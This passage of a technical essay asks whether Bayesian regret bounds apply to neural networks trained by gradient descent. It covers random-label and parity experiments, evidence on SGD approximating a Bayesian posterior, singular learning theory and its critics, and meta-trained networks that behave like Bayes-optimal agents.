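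Any guarantee that limits the gap between training and test accuracy based only on the network and the training method must set the same limit for both runs, since neither changed. Inception's gap on random labels was about 90 percentage points, so the limit must be at least that large. For the real labels, this would guarantee a test accuracy of only about 10%, when the actual figure was nearly 86%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as a learning algorithm that "does not have a simple model class, yet generalizes well". The older theory would have looked much better if the networks had failed to fit the random labels, or had needed a hundred times as many steps.

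The comments on a post about AI safety terminology, *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, include an exchange about what this means for theory. The two commenters appear to be the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Abram Demski, though some copies of the thread omit their names. Shah's main complaint was that theoretical work on generalization didn't seem to be trying to explain why networks learn programs that work on new data when they can also memorize random labels. Since the same network can do both, he argued, an explanation must assume something about the data or the process that produced them. He thought theorists were reluctant to make such assumptions.

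Demski replied that infra-Bayesianism does make such an assumption, namely that some partial models of the world are useful. He contrasted this with Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method whose hypotheses are computer programs that model everything the agent observes. Networks and people mostly use fast models that are much smaller than the universe, and Solomonoff induction gives no reason to expect these to work. We could have lived in a universe where they failed because predicting anything required tracking every low-level detail. Infra-Bayesian theory guarantees, roughly, that if an agent could earn a certain reward by believing some partial model, it will eventually do at least that well.

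Shah wrote that he was "pretty convinced by this". He restated the assumption as the claim that some partial model describes the world well enough to give a non-vacuous regret bound, and he agreed that this was reasonable. He still thought current work was making little progress on whether an AI would keep its intended objective in new situations, though infra-Bayesianism might eventually help.

Demski and Shah disagreed about neural networks. Demski suspected that a large network starts as a random mixture of many small models, and that training removes the ones that fit the data badly. The result would be close to a Bayesian posterior, so he expected it to generalize. Shah found it no less surprising for such a network to generalize well than for any other billion-bit program to do so. Neither thought the answer mattered much for which theory would help with alignment.

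Demski's assumption distinguishes real labels from random ones, as Shah wanted, because no partial model helps predict a random label. But it is an assumption about the world and doesn't explain why SGD would find the useful models.

The experiment is also less of a problem for Bayesian theory than for theories that treat every function in a class alike, because a Bayesian predictor can fit random labels and still learn from real ones. Suppose it divides half of its prior weight equally among all possible labellings of the 50,000 images and the other half among rules, with more weight on simpler ones. If the labels are random, the log(1/w) bound is about 166,000 bits, or 3.3 bits per label, which is no better than guessing. If a rule with a 10,000-bit description gives the right labels, the bound is about 0.2 bits per label.

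A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* made a similar point, noting that a standard 2014 textbook already covered methods that weight parts of a large class of functions unequally. On this view, the experiment shows only that SGD must favour some functions over others and that theorists hadn't found the right measure of complexity. The Bayesian account still holds, but only if its prior contains the assumption about the data that Shah asked for.

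### Parities

Data can also contain a simple pattern that gradient descent fails to find. Suppose each input is a string of d bits, and its label is "odd" if a secret subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones, and "even" otherwise. If the secret positions are the first and third, for instance, 1011 is even and 1001 is odd. This kind of rule is called a parity.

With 50 bits there are 2⁵⁰ possible parities, or about a quadrillion. By the log(1/w) bound, a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior over them has a total regret of at most log₂ 2⁵⁰ = 50 bits. Each example whose label doesn't already follow from earlier ones rules out exactly half of the remaining parities, so only the right one is left after about 52 random examples, on average. Each example is a linear equation in 50 unknowns, which record whether each position is in the subset, so a computer can solve for the parity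 by ordinary elimination in roughly 50³ = 125,000 steps, without checking every possibility.

Gradient descent does much worse. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer to predict labels given by randomly chosen parities. The network was wide enough to represent every parity, but its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d increased. At around d = 30, it did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

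They also proved a theorem that explains the failure. Fix the network's weights, and compute the gradient of its average loss for each of the 2ᵈ possible parities. The variance of these gradients across parities is at most

G²/2ᵈ,

where G² is a limit on the average squared size of the derivatives of the network's output. The proof uses the fact that any two parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, which makes them uncorrelated. The gradient depends on the secret parity only through that parity's correlation with the derivatives. But the squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most G², so on average each parity gets at most G²/2ᵈ.

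For d = 50, the gradient for the right parity typically differs from the average gradient by about G/2²⁵, or one part in 33 million. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of b examples, with a random error of around G/√b. The batch would need about a quadrillion examples to bring this error down to the size of the difference. The limit doesn't depend directly on the network's depth or width, so a bigger network doesn't help unless it makes G enormous.

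Even when a problem consists of simple parts, gradient descent may need extra information during training to find them. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each input was a set of k small images of a sloping line, and the label depended on whether an odd or even number of the lines sloped downwards. A network trained only on this label learned slowly, and for large k made no progress in 20,000 steps. When the researchers also trained part of the network to recognize the slope of each line, the whole network learned much faster, and 2,500 steps were enough for their comparison.

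None of this proves that SGD can't learn parities. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual random inputs. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) predicts that SGD itself can learn random parities efficiently if the network starts from carefully chosen weights, which needn't depend on the secret subset.

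*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves a much more general result. SGD can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples, as long as bρ is small, where b is the batch size and ρ is the size of the rounding error in the gradients. One example changes the average over a batch by about 1/b, so if ρ is well below 1/b, the gradient still carries information about individual examples. If bρ² is large, rounding hides even the random variation between batches. SGD can then learn only what an algorithm could learn from approximate averages over the whole population, and such algorithms can't learn parities efficiently.

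SGD could therefore learn parities by carrying out elimination, but only on a network whose structure and starting weights someone had designed for the purpose. By the same theorem, SGD can also simulate bad algorithms, so knowing that SGD trained an agent is not enough to prove a regret bound or rule one out. A proof would also have to use facts about the network and its starting weights.

A defender of Kosoy's claim could reply that the natural prior gives random parities almost no weight, and that real data may rarely contain 50-bit parities. Kosoy already wants a prior over hypotheses that an efficient algorithm can learn, which might seem to exclude parities.

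This reply works better for noisy parities than for exact ones. If a small share of the labels are wrong, elimination fails, because one false equation can make the whole solution wrong. Most theorists believe that no efficient algorithm can learn noisy parities in general, which is a good reason to exclude them from a tractable prior. But exact parities can be learned with a regret of 50 bits and very little computation. The only reason to exclude them is that ordinary networks trained by SGD don't find them. Excluding them for that reason would make the prior depend on the training method, which would weaken the case for calling it natural.

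These results also concern networks that must learn the parity through weight updates. A trained system that can write code might instead recognize the problem from examples in its input and solve it with Gaussian elimination.

### Laws of training instead of bounds

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of deep learning is emerging that looks more like physics than classical learning theory. This theory, which they call learning mechanics, describes how networks change during training, mostly through coarse statistics such as the average loss. They favour accurate predictions of typical behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. For example, where a bound might guarantee that a network's error stays below 20%, a law of learning mechanics would predict the actual error, and an experiment could show that the prediction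 was wrong.

Its best-known practical success is μP, a way of setting up networks. The best learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights, falls as networks get wider under the usual set-up but stays nearly constant under μP. Developers can therefore find a good rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. The theory behind μP describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes. Researchers have also measured regular patterns in how quickly loss falls as models and datasets grow, but no one can yet predict this from first principles.

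Simon and colleagues take statistical theories seriously, and accept that deep learning probably has an implicit bias towards simple functions that generalize well and that the huge number of weights makes training easier. But they think these answers are incomplete until someone shows how training produces the bias, and they expect the explanation to depend on particular properties of networks and natural data. They say singular learning theory, which takes a Bayesian view of training, has the same goal but uses different tools.

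One of their open questions is whether deep learning minimizes some precise measure of complexity among the functions with low loss. If it does, learning mechanics might also supply part of the prior that Kosoy's claim needs. A theorist can turn such a measure into a prior by giving each function f a weight proportional to 2^(−C(f)), where C(f) is the function's complexity in bits.

However, learning mechanics cannot replace a regret bound. A law could predict an agent's average loss to within 1% even if a disaster occurred once in every 10,000 steps. Most results in learning mechanics also concern prediction, and Simon and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the areas where they hope to apply simple solvable models of networks.

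*Quick Paper Review*, a response whose author also wrote *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, finds the case for some kind of theory stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful. It argues that learning mechanics has so far mainly explained facts that experimenters already knew, and that it doesn't address which algorithm a particular network has learned. In comments elsewhere, the reviewer complained that the field had "dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting".

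One commenter on the review argued instead that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about the largest language models, the missing explanation is probably in the data. The reviewer replied that data can't be the full explanation, because a rock doesn't generalize however much data it gets. Both are partly right. The random-label experiment changed only the data, while the parity results show one learning method failing on data that another handles easily.

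A few days later the reviewer took back part of this criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after reading more work on infinitely wide networks. For one version of the infinite-width limit, theorists proved that training converges and derived non-trivial bounds on generalization. But the network's internal features stay essentially fixed in that limit, and some real networks outperform it. Another version lets the features change during training, and research on it led to μP. The reviewer now credits this line of research with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions, but still considers a theory that explains why SGD generalizes "far from established".

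Other critics of classical theory want a more Bayesian replacement. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that deep learning theory makes the wrong assumptions and pursues the wrong objectives, and that a useful theory will probably build on singular learning theory. A commenter on the reviewer's second post suggested that singular learning theory had already explained why SGD generalizes, because simpler functions take up more of the space of possible weights and are easier to find. Others objected that the theory describes Bayesian learning, which is a different process from SGD. One of them still expects the gap between the two to narrow, with the Bayesian probabilities of regions of weight space determining much of where SGD goes.

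## Does gradient descent pick functions as a Bayesian posterior would?

Critics correctly object that singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning instead of SGD, but the two could still give similar results. A Bayesian learner's posterior is its probability distribution over hypotheses after seeing the data. If the prior is the distribution of a network's random starting weights, SGD might arrive at each function with about the probability that the posterior assigns to it. The Bayesian regret bound would then apply to SGD too.

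### The bound SGD might inherit

The log(1/w) bound is useless for a single setting of a network's weights. The weights vary continuously, so any exact setting has a prior probability of zero. But the same argument works for a region. Let G be a set of weight settings θ, and let w(G) be its prior volume, meaning the probability that a random draw from the prior falls in G. The mixture's probability for the data x is at least the part that comes from G:

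ξ(x) ≥ w(G) · (average of P_θ(x) over G),

where P_θ(x) is the probability that the network with weights θ gives to the data. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so taking negative logarithms gives

−log ξ(x) ≤ log(1/w(G)) + (average of −log P_θ(x) over G).

The mixture's regret relative to the best weights is therefore at most log(1/w(G)) plus the average excess loss of the weights in G. Suppose G contains the weights within 0.001 bits per symbol of the best, and these make up a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the prior. Over a million symbols, each term is then at most 1,000 bits, so the regret is at most 0.002 bits per symbol. A stricter threshold for G would lower the excess loss but raise log(1/w(G)), so the tightest bound comes from balancing the two.

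In *The Universality Lens*, Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) prove a version of this bound for data whose true source is in the hypothesis class. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, so they think it explains how networks with far more weights than training examples can learn. They call a function simple if a large volume of weight settings comes close to computing it. By this measure, all functions in a linear model are about equally complex, while the volumes in a neural network vary enormously because many different settings of the weights can compute the same function.

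### One trained network is not the mixture

The bound applies to a predictor that averages the forecasts of all the networks in the posterior, whereas a training run produces one network. Suppose two networks are equally probable after training. One assigns 99% probability to the next symbol being a 1, and the other assigns 1%. Their average forecast is 50%, which loses one bit whatever the symbol is. A network drawn at random from the two loses almost nothing if it is right and 6.6 bits if it is wrong, or 3.3 bits on average.

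The gap is smaller for a learner that only has to name the more likely label. If the posterior accurately gives one of two labels probability p, the best guess is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A guess based on a single draw from the posterior is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most twice the error rate of the best guess.

Feder and colleagues suggest closing the gap by training several networks with a method that samples from the posterior, then combining their forecasts. The learner is then an ensemble, so the bound would not cover a single network trained and deployed on its own.

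The bound on total regret also assumes that the learner updates after every symbol. For a learner that stops updating, Feder and colleagues bound the expected excess loss on the next symbol by the excess loss allowed within G plus the average of log(1/w(G | data)), where w(G | data) is the posterior probability of G. If the posterior puts 90% of its probability on the good weights in G, the second term is about 0.15 bits. The bound is useful only if training has supplied enough data to concentrate the posterior on G. Posterior sampling for agents avoids this requirement by drawing a new hypothesis as data come in, but a network with fixed weights is a single draw that never changes.

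### When the noise in SGD imitates a posterior

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when ordinary SGD would produce samples from a posterior. With a constant learning rate, SGD first moves towards a minimum of the loss and then bounces around it, because each small batch gives a slightly wrong gradient. Eventually, the probability of finding the weights in any given place stops changing. These probabilities make up the stationary distribution, which the trainer can alter by changing the learning rate or the batch size.

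The case of a single weight shows how the match works. Suppose that near its minimum the average loss is aθ²/2, so a larger a means a steeper valley, and that the gradient from one random example has variance b². With learning rate ε and batches of S examples, the stationary distribution is a bell curve with variance

εb²/(2aS).

With N training examples and a nearly flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(aN). The weights under gradient descent have the same variance when the learning rate is ε = 2S/(b²N). A higher learning rate scatters the weights too widely, and a lower one keeps them too close to the minimum. With many weights, a single learning rate can match the posterior exactly only if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction. Mandt and colleagues calculate the learning rate that gives the closest match, and show how rescaling the steps in different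 directions can improve it.

Their derivation assumes the gradient noise is Gaussian and equally strong throughout the region SGD visits. It also assumes the steps are small enough to approximate continuous motion and the loss curves upwards in every direction. They acknowledge that SGD often violates these assumptions early in training.

Neural networks violate the last assumption even at the end of training. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, point out that the minima of a network's loss are usually degenerate, meaning that the loss is flat in some directions. For example, doubling the weights leading into a ReLU unit and halving those leading out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Along such a direction, a is zero, so the formula gives an infinite variance.

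Another method, Langevin dynamics, adds artificial noise to the gradient to match the posterior more exactly. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that the long-run probability of a setting of the weights is then proportional to e^(−C/T), where C is the total loss over the training data and T is a temperature that depends on the noise. At T = 1, this distribution is the posterior. The chance that a draw lands in a particular valley of the loss depends on the posterior probability of the whole valley, so a broad valley can receive more draws than a deeper but narrow one. The paper gives this as the reason a single draw from the posterior often does better on new data than the weights with the lowest loss.

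These results describe where the weights end up in the long run, and real training may stop well before then. Trainers also commonly lower the learning rate during training, which stops the random movement of the weights that the theory relies on. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether SGD imitates a posterior in practice.

### Counting the functions that SGD finds

The most thorough experiment is by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They compared functions instead of weights, so flat directions did not matter. For a training set S, they defined two probabilities for each function f:

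- P_B(f|S) is the posterior probability of f. Imagine drawing random weights again and again and keeping only the networks that classify every training example correctly. P_B(f|S) is the share of those networks that compute f.
- P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that training arrives at f. Each run starts from random weights and normally stops after the first pass through the data at which the network classifies every training example correctly.

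Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same label to every image in a small test set. With 100 test images and two labels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, or about 10³⁰.

| Data | Task | Main networks | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Odd or even | Two hidden layers of 1,024 units | 10,000 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Two groups of garments | The same, and convolutional networks | 10,000 | 100 |
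| IMDb (film reviews) | Positive or negative | LSTM, a network for sequences | 45,000 | 50 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | Structure or none | Three hidden layers of 256 units | 301 | 50 |

To estimate P_SGD, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each function appeared. To estimate P_B, they used a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide. They couldn't draw random weights instead, because almost no random network fits thousands of examples. With squared-error loss, they could sample the Gaussian process's posterior directly. With cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification, they needed a further approximation, and the estimates of P_SGD and P_B matched less closely.

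One experiment on MNIST with squared-error loss compared a million SGD runs with a million draws from the posterior. For the most common functions, the probability under SGD and the posterior probability usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function has a posterior probability of only 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 99.96% of the posterior draws and 97.7% of the SGD runs. The paper's main text shows the match in plots but gives no correlation coefficient. Results were similar for several variants of SGD, including Adam, and for the other datasets and networks.

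A tenfold difference in probability adds little log loss. Suppose a predictor forecasts the test labels using the full distribution of SGD runs, and that distribution gives the correct labelling at least a tenth of the probability the posterior gives it. The predictor's total loss over the hundred images is then at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, more than the Bayesian mixture's. So an ensemble of thousands of these small networks would have nearly the same bound as the posterior, but a single network from the ensemble would not.

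Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of these networks' inductive bias. The bias is already present in random networks, which are far more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), compared two variants of SGD with approximate Bayesian inference on a small Boolean function. It also found similar probabilities, and some possible evidence that SGD sometimes diverges from the posterior.

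The proposed explanation is that if one function occupies billions of times more of the weight space than another, training is also likely to reach it from many more starting points. This is a plausibility argument, not a proof, and Mingard and colleagues don't expect the match to hold for an arbitrary learner. The explanation implies that the match should weaken when the differences in volume are smaller, and one of their experiments supports this.

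### Where the match breaks down

In that experiment, Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the MNIST training labels. The average test error was 5.8% for the Bayesian model and 13.4% for the networks trained by gradient descent. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3% of the trained networks ended at one of them. Agents in the real world will often have noisy data, so this is a serious limit on how well the Bayesian model describes trained agents.

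Mingard and colleagues also found what they call second-order differences on clean data. When they trained with Adam on MNIST, the average error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images, 2.20% with batches of 128 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Raising the learning rate fourfold with batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14%. The posterior doesn't depend on the batch size or the learning rate, so it can't explain these changes.

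Calling the differences "second-order" is fair when explaining why networks generalize at all, since a random labelling would be wrong half the time, but they matter more for regret. An error rate of 2.67% instead of 1.13% means about 15 extra mistakes in every thousand decisions. If that gap stays fixed, the total number of extra mistakes eventually exceeds any sublinear bound.

The comparison also depends on the Gaussian process approximating the posterior of a finite network well. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020), using Monte Carlo sampling at finite width, found larger differences between SGD and Bayesian networks. Theories of infinite-width training don't settle the question either. Mingard and colleagues tested the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent with infinite width and infinitely small steps. The functions it produced accounted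 for only 65.8% of the SGD runs, missing some that both SGD and the Gaussian process produced often.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) sampled the posteriors of finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the weights as a particle that rolls across the loss surface and receives random pushes. In the long run, the particle spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The method takes so much computation that the experiments needed hundreds of specialized chips, even for networks that are small by current standards.

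Averaging the sampled networks gave better predictions than either ordinary training or an ensemble of separately trained networks. Such an ensemble is the natural stand-in for the distribution of SGD runs, and its predictions differed noticeably from the posterior's. Other researchers had found that a tempered posterior, which gives the data more or less influence than Bayes' rule would, can predict better than the exact one, but Izmailov and colleagues traced most of this effect to data augmentation. The exact posterior did surprisingly badly, though, when the test data came from a different distribution from the training data. So a close match to the posterior would not always be desirable, particularly for an agent whose surroundings change.

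SGD's failure on parities in the previous section doesn't show that it departs from the Bayesian posterior given by its network's prior. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof that random ReLU networks tend to compute functions that rarely change when one input bit flips. A parity changes whenever any bit in the secret subset flips, so random networks probably compute large parities very rarely. A Bayesian learner whose prior matched the functions random networks compute would then need a lot of data to learn a large parity. The Bayesian learner that succeeded in the previous section started from a uniform prior over parities, which a network doesn't have.

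### The free energy formula

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes the posterior of models with degenerate minima. Its central quantity is the free energy,

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(θ)) w(θ) dθ,

where L_n(θ) is the average log loss of the weights θ on n examples and w(θ) is the prior. Since exp(−nL_n(θ)) is the probability that θ gives to the data, the free energy is simply the total log loss of the Bayesian mixture. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, give Watanabe's approximation for large n:

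F_n ≈ nL_n(θ₀) + λ log n,

leaving out smaller terms. The first term is the total loss of the best weights θ₀, so the mixture's regret is about λ log n. The number λ is the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter.

The volume bound explains the formula. The volume of weights whose average loss is within δ of the minimum shrinks roughly like δ^λ. With δ = 1/n, the total excess loss of these weights over n examples is at most 1, and log(1/w(G)) is λ log n plus a constant. If the loss is an ordinary bowl in d weights, λ = d/2, because the good weights form a d-dimensional ball whose radius is proportional to √δ. Flat directions in the loss make λ smaller.

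Hennick and De Baerdemacker estimated λ at about 39 near the trained weights of a language model with 33 million weights, where the bowl formula would give 16.5 million. For a million examples, λ log n is about 780 bits with their estimate and about 330 million bits with the bowl formula. The larger figure is over 300 bits per example, which would make the bound vacuous for most purposes. The smaller figure would be an excellent bound if λ log n were accurate for that network at that number of examples and if SGD behaved like the mixture.

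### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, doubts that the formula explains why neural networks generalize. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he objects to the theory's account of Bayesian learning. He rejects the separate objection that networks learn by gradient descent and not by Bayesian updating, because he thinks the experiments show that the two are similar.

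The main objection is that a small λ does not have to mean a simple function. Which functions have a small λ depends on how a model turns its weights into functions, and Skalse argues that the theory leaves this out. He constructs a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials up to the fourth degree, and argues that its degenerate geometry favours a complicated polynomial over a simpler one that fits the data equally well. He also objects that the main theorems concern the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains why learning works, while the puzzle is why networks do well with much less data.

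Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who co-wrote the toy-model paper, accepted much of this. He thought that the theory came close to explaining how any model with so many parameters can generalize, apart from several open problems, including how the posterior relates to SGD. He agreed that it was far from explaining why neural networks generalize on real data. According to another reply, apparently also his, the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD is probably bigger than Skalse believes.

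Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected, in a comment on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, that λ does depend on the prior and on how the model turns weights into functions. He is correct, since changing either can change the volume of good weights. But his objection doesn't answer Skalse's point that someone still has to show that a small λ corresponds to a simple function in neural networks. Skalse expects that it usually does, and he agreed that his polynomial example was pathological.

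Another commenter thought that the difference between SGD and sampling mattered much more than many people realize, citing networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face), which sometimes memorize the examples although they could learn the general rule. Skalse replied that the posterior also gives the memorizing solution some probability, so SGD should find it sometimes. A large difference between that probability and how often SGD memorizes would count against his view. This is a good test and would take little compute for small networks, but neither of them offered any data.

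A later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, questions whether the formula describes even Bayesian learning in realistic networks. The formula holds the number of weights fixed while the number of examples grows without limit. A large network might need an exponentially large dataset before the formula becomes a reliable approximation. The formula also assumes that the loss is exactly flat in some directions, but small imperfections can make it only nearly flat.

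The post illustrates this with the problem of approximating a large table of weights by a product of two smaller ones. The relevant singular values would have to fall into a group that is exactly zero and a group that is clearly larger. In trained networks they shrink gradually, roughly as a power law, and treating the small ones as zero makes the predicted free energy badly wrong. This objection affects the λ log n formula but not the volume bound, which holds for any number of examples and any shape of the loss. However, using the volume bound would require measuring the volume of good weights directly.

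### Two direct comparisons

Chen and colleagues compared SGD with the posterior in a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six numbers into two and tries to reconstruct them. Its weights map each input to a vector in the plane, and at the important critical points the tips of these vectors form regular polygons. Going from five corners to six lowers the loss from 0.0687 to 0.0482 but raises λ from 7 to 8.5.

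The free energy formula implies that the posterior should favour the pentagon when there are few examples and the hexagon when there are many, because λ log n matters more when n is small. Chen and colleagues calculated that the posterior should switch at about 600 examples. When they sampled it, they saw the switch between 600 and 700.

They then trained networks with SGD on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. The loss fell in sudden steps, with long plateaus near the polygons they had identified theoretically. The estimated λ rose with each drop in the loss, much as in the posterior. But they did not see SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest the move may be possible but very unlikely on any one step, for example because a region of high loss lies between the two.

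Chen and colleagues propose that each sudden change during SGD has a corresponding change in the posterior, but that a change in the posterior may have no counterpart in SGD. Their analysis supported this for most of the changes they observed and was inconclusive for two. Posterior changes without a counterpart are a problem for a regret bound because a network that stays at the pentagon incurs the higher loss on every new example, while the mixture's regret grows only like log n.

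Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to correct for regions that are hard for SGD to reach. They found that late in training the weights usually drift more slowly than they would under ordinary random motion, and they model this as diffusion through a porous material. Large regions of good weights trap SGD and slow it down. In their model, the long-run distribution of SGD within a region is a tempered version of the posterior, with an adjustment that depends on λ and on how freely SGD can move.

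To test this, they trained many small networks on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, sorted the solutions into clusters and compared the clusters' frequencies with an approximate posterior. SGD reached one cluster more often than the posterior predicted. After the adjustment, the two distributions were almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

This supports the idea that SGD is Bayesian up to a correction for accessibility, but the test was lenient. The correction contains a free length scale, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose by checking how well the theoretical distribution fitted the observed SGD solutions. A stricter test would fix the scale on one problem and use it to predict results on another. Their theory also assumes large batches and doesn't explicitly cover Adam, which many developers use instead of plain SGD. The abstract of the version they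 published in 2026 applies the result to SGD's steady state "if it exists", and they acknowledge that noisy labels could prevent SGD from settling into one.

### Large models and agents

Nobody could repeat the function-counting experiment as designed on a frontier model, because it requires at least 10,000 training runs, and doubling the size of the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed. The definitions would also have to change, because P_SGD(f|S) counts only networks that classify every training example correctly, whereas a large language model assigns probabilities to text and never predicts all of its training data perfectly. Researchers could instead train a few dozen medium-sized models and compare their average forecasts with those of an approximate posterior. This would test how well the two match overall but would miss any function that appears in fewer than one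 run in a hundred, including any that behave badly.

Reinforcement learning raises a deeper problem, because both probabilities in the experiment refer to a fixed training set S, but an agent's actions help determine its data. Suppose two copies of an agent start from different random weights and play the same two-armed slot machine. One happens to favour the left lever and the other the right, so each sees mostly the payoffs of the lever it favours. Their training sets therefore differ, and there is no single posterior to compare them with.

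Even a perfect match to the posterior on each agent's own data would not ensure enough exploration. Posterior sampling still tries a neglected lever now and then, because that lever has the highest expected reward in some of its draws. A network that SGD has trained to repeat whatever has produced high rewards so far may never try that lever, unless its developers add some other way to make it explore.

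*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* at least gives researchers a generalized posterior over policies, with regret in place of the usual loss. For a small maze or a slot machine, they could train thousands of agents, count how often each policy appears and compare the counts with the posterior. They would also need to record how much each agent explored, since two agents with the same final policy can have lost very different amounts of reward while learning it.

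## Do trained networks themselves learn like Bayesians, and with what regret?

Comparing SGD with a posterior is about learning during training, but a network can also learn after its weights are fixed. A language model given several solved puzzles of an unfamiliar kind often does better on the next one. This is called in-context learning, and its effects last only while the examples remain in the model's input.

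SGD and the finished network are separate learners. SGD learns by changing the weights, while the finished network learns by processing its input. A regret bound could hold for the finished network even if SGD does not resemble any Bayesian method. Once an agent is in use, the finished network's regret usually matters more than SGD's, because the mistakes made during training are in the past.

### Why training on many tasks favours the Bayesian answer

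Suppose a trainer repeatedly picks a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, tosses it 20 times, and trains a network to predict each toss from the earlier ones. The network isn't given the coin's bias, so after 7 heads in 10 tosses it must give one forecast for all the coins that could have produced that result. Across the training data, the next toss after 7 heads in 10 is heads two-thirds of the time, so a forecast of 2/3 has the lowest expected log loss. Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives the same answer, (7 + 1)/(10 + 2).

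The trainer samples coins from the prior, so the training data already contain the right proportions and nobody has to compute a posterior.

Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, and it extends to agents that act. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) gives separate training methods for predictors, Thompson samplers and Bayes-optimal agents. To produce a Bayes-optimal agent, the trainers reward the network for its total return over whole episodes. Exploring is then worthwhile in training whenever it would be for a Bayesian agent with the same prior.

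Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether training reaches this optimum. They chose 14 kinds of task for which the Bayes-optimal solution can be computed. Ten were prediction tasks, such as predicting the flips of a biased coin, and four involved choosing between the two levers of a slot machine. They trained small LSTMs, networks that carry a memory from one step to the next, on episodes of 20 steps. On the slot machines, the Bayesian agent ranked the levers by their Gittins indices, numbers that give the exactly optimal balance between exploring and exploiting.

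After training, the networks' behaviour was nearly indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents'. On a slot machine with payoffs of 0 or 1, the two had essentially the same cumulative regret, even when episodes lasted 30 steps instead of the 20 used in training. Networks with different random starting weights also converged to the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues then compared the agents' internal states. They could translate an LSTM's memory into the matching Bayesian agent's state and recover nearly the same outputs. Translating in the other direction often worked less well. A Bayesian coin predictor needs to store only how many heads and tails it has seen, whereas an LSTM may store heads-tails-heads differently from tails-heads-heads. Storing this unnecessary detail doesn't reduce the network's reward.

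For tasks like these, a bound on the Bayesian agent's regret carries over to the trained network with a small added error. But the tasks are tiny, with only one or a few unknown numbers each. Mikulik and colleagues point out that in more complex domains the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not find it. Usually nobody can compute the optimal policy in those domains to compare it with the network's.

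### When the training tasks run out

In those experiments, every episode used a new task drawn from a smooth prior. A real training set contains a limited number of tasks, so a network could end up with a prior over only those tasks or one over the wider population they came from.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, set up an experiment to tell them apart. Each task is a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The network sees up to 16 examples, each consisting of a random vector x and the answer

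y = w·x + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 0.25. It has to predict each answer from the examples before it. The researchers picked M task vectors from a Gaussian distribution, trained a transformer on those M tasks alone, and compared its predictions with those of two Bayesian predictors:

- The memorizing predictor gives equal prior weight to the M training tasks and none to any other. It has the lowest possible average loss on the training tasks.
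- The generalizing predictor uses the whole Gaussian distribution as its prior. It is equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line to the examples while keeping the estimated w from growing too large.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorizing predictor, a Bayesian with the training tasks as its prior, and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of each task made the network more like the memorizing predictor. Above the threshold, more examples made it more like ridge regression, and it had a higher training loss than the memorizing predictor but did much better on new tasks.

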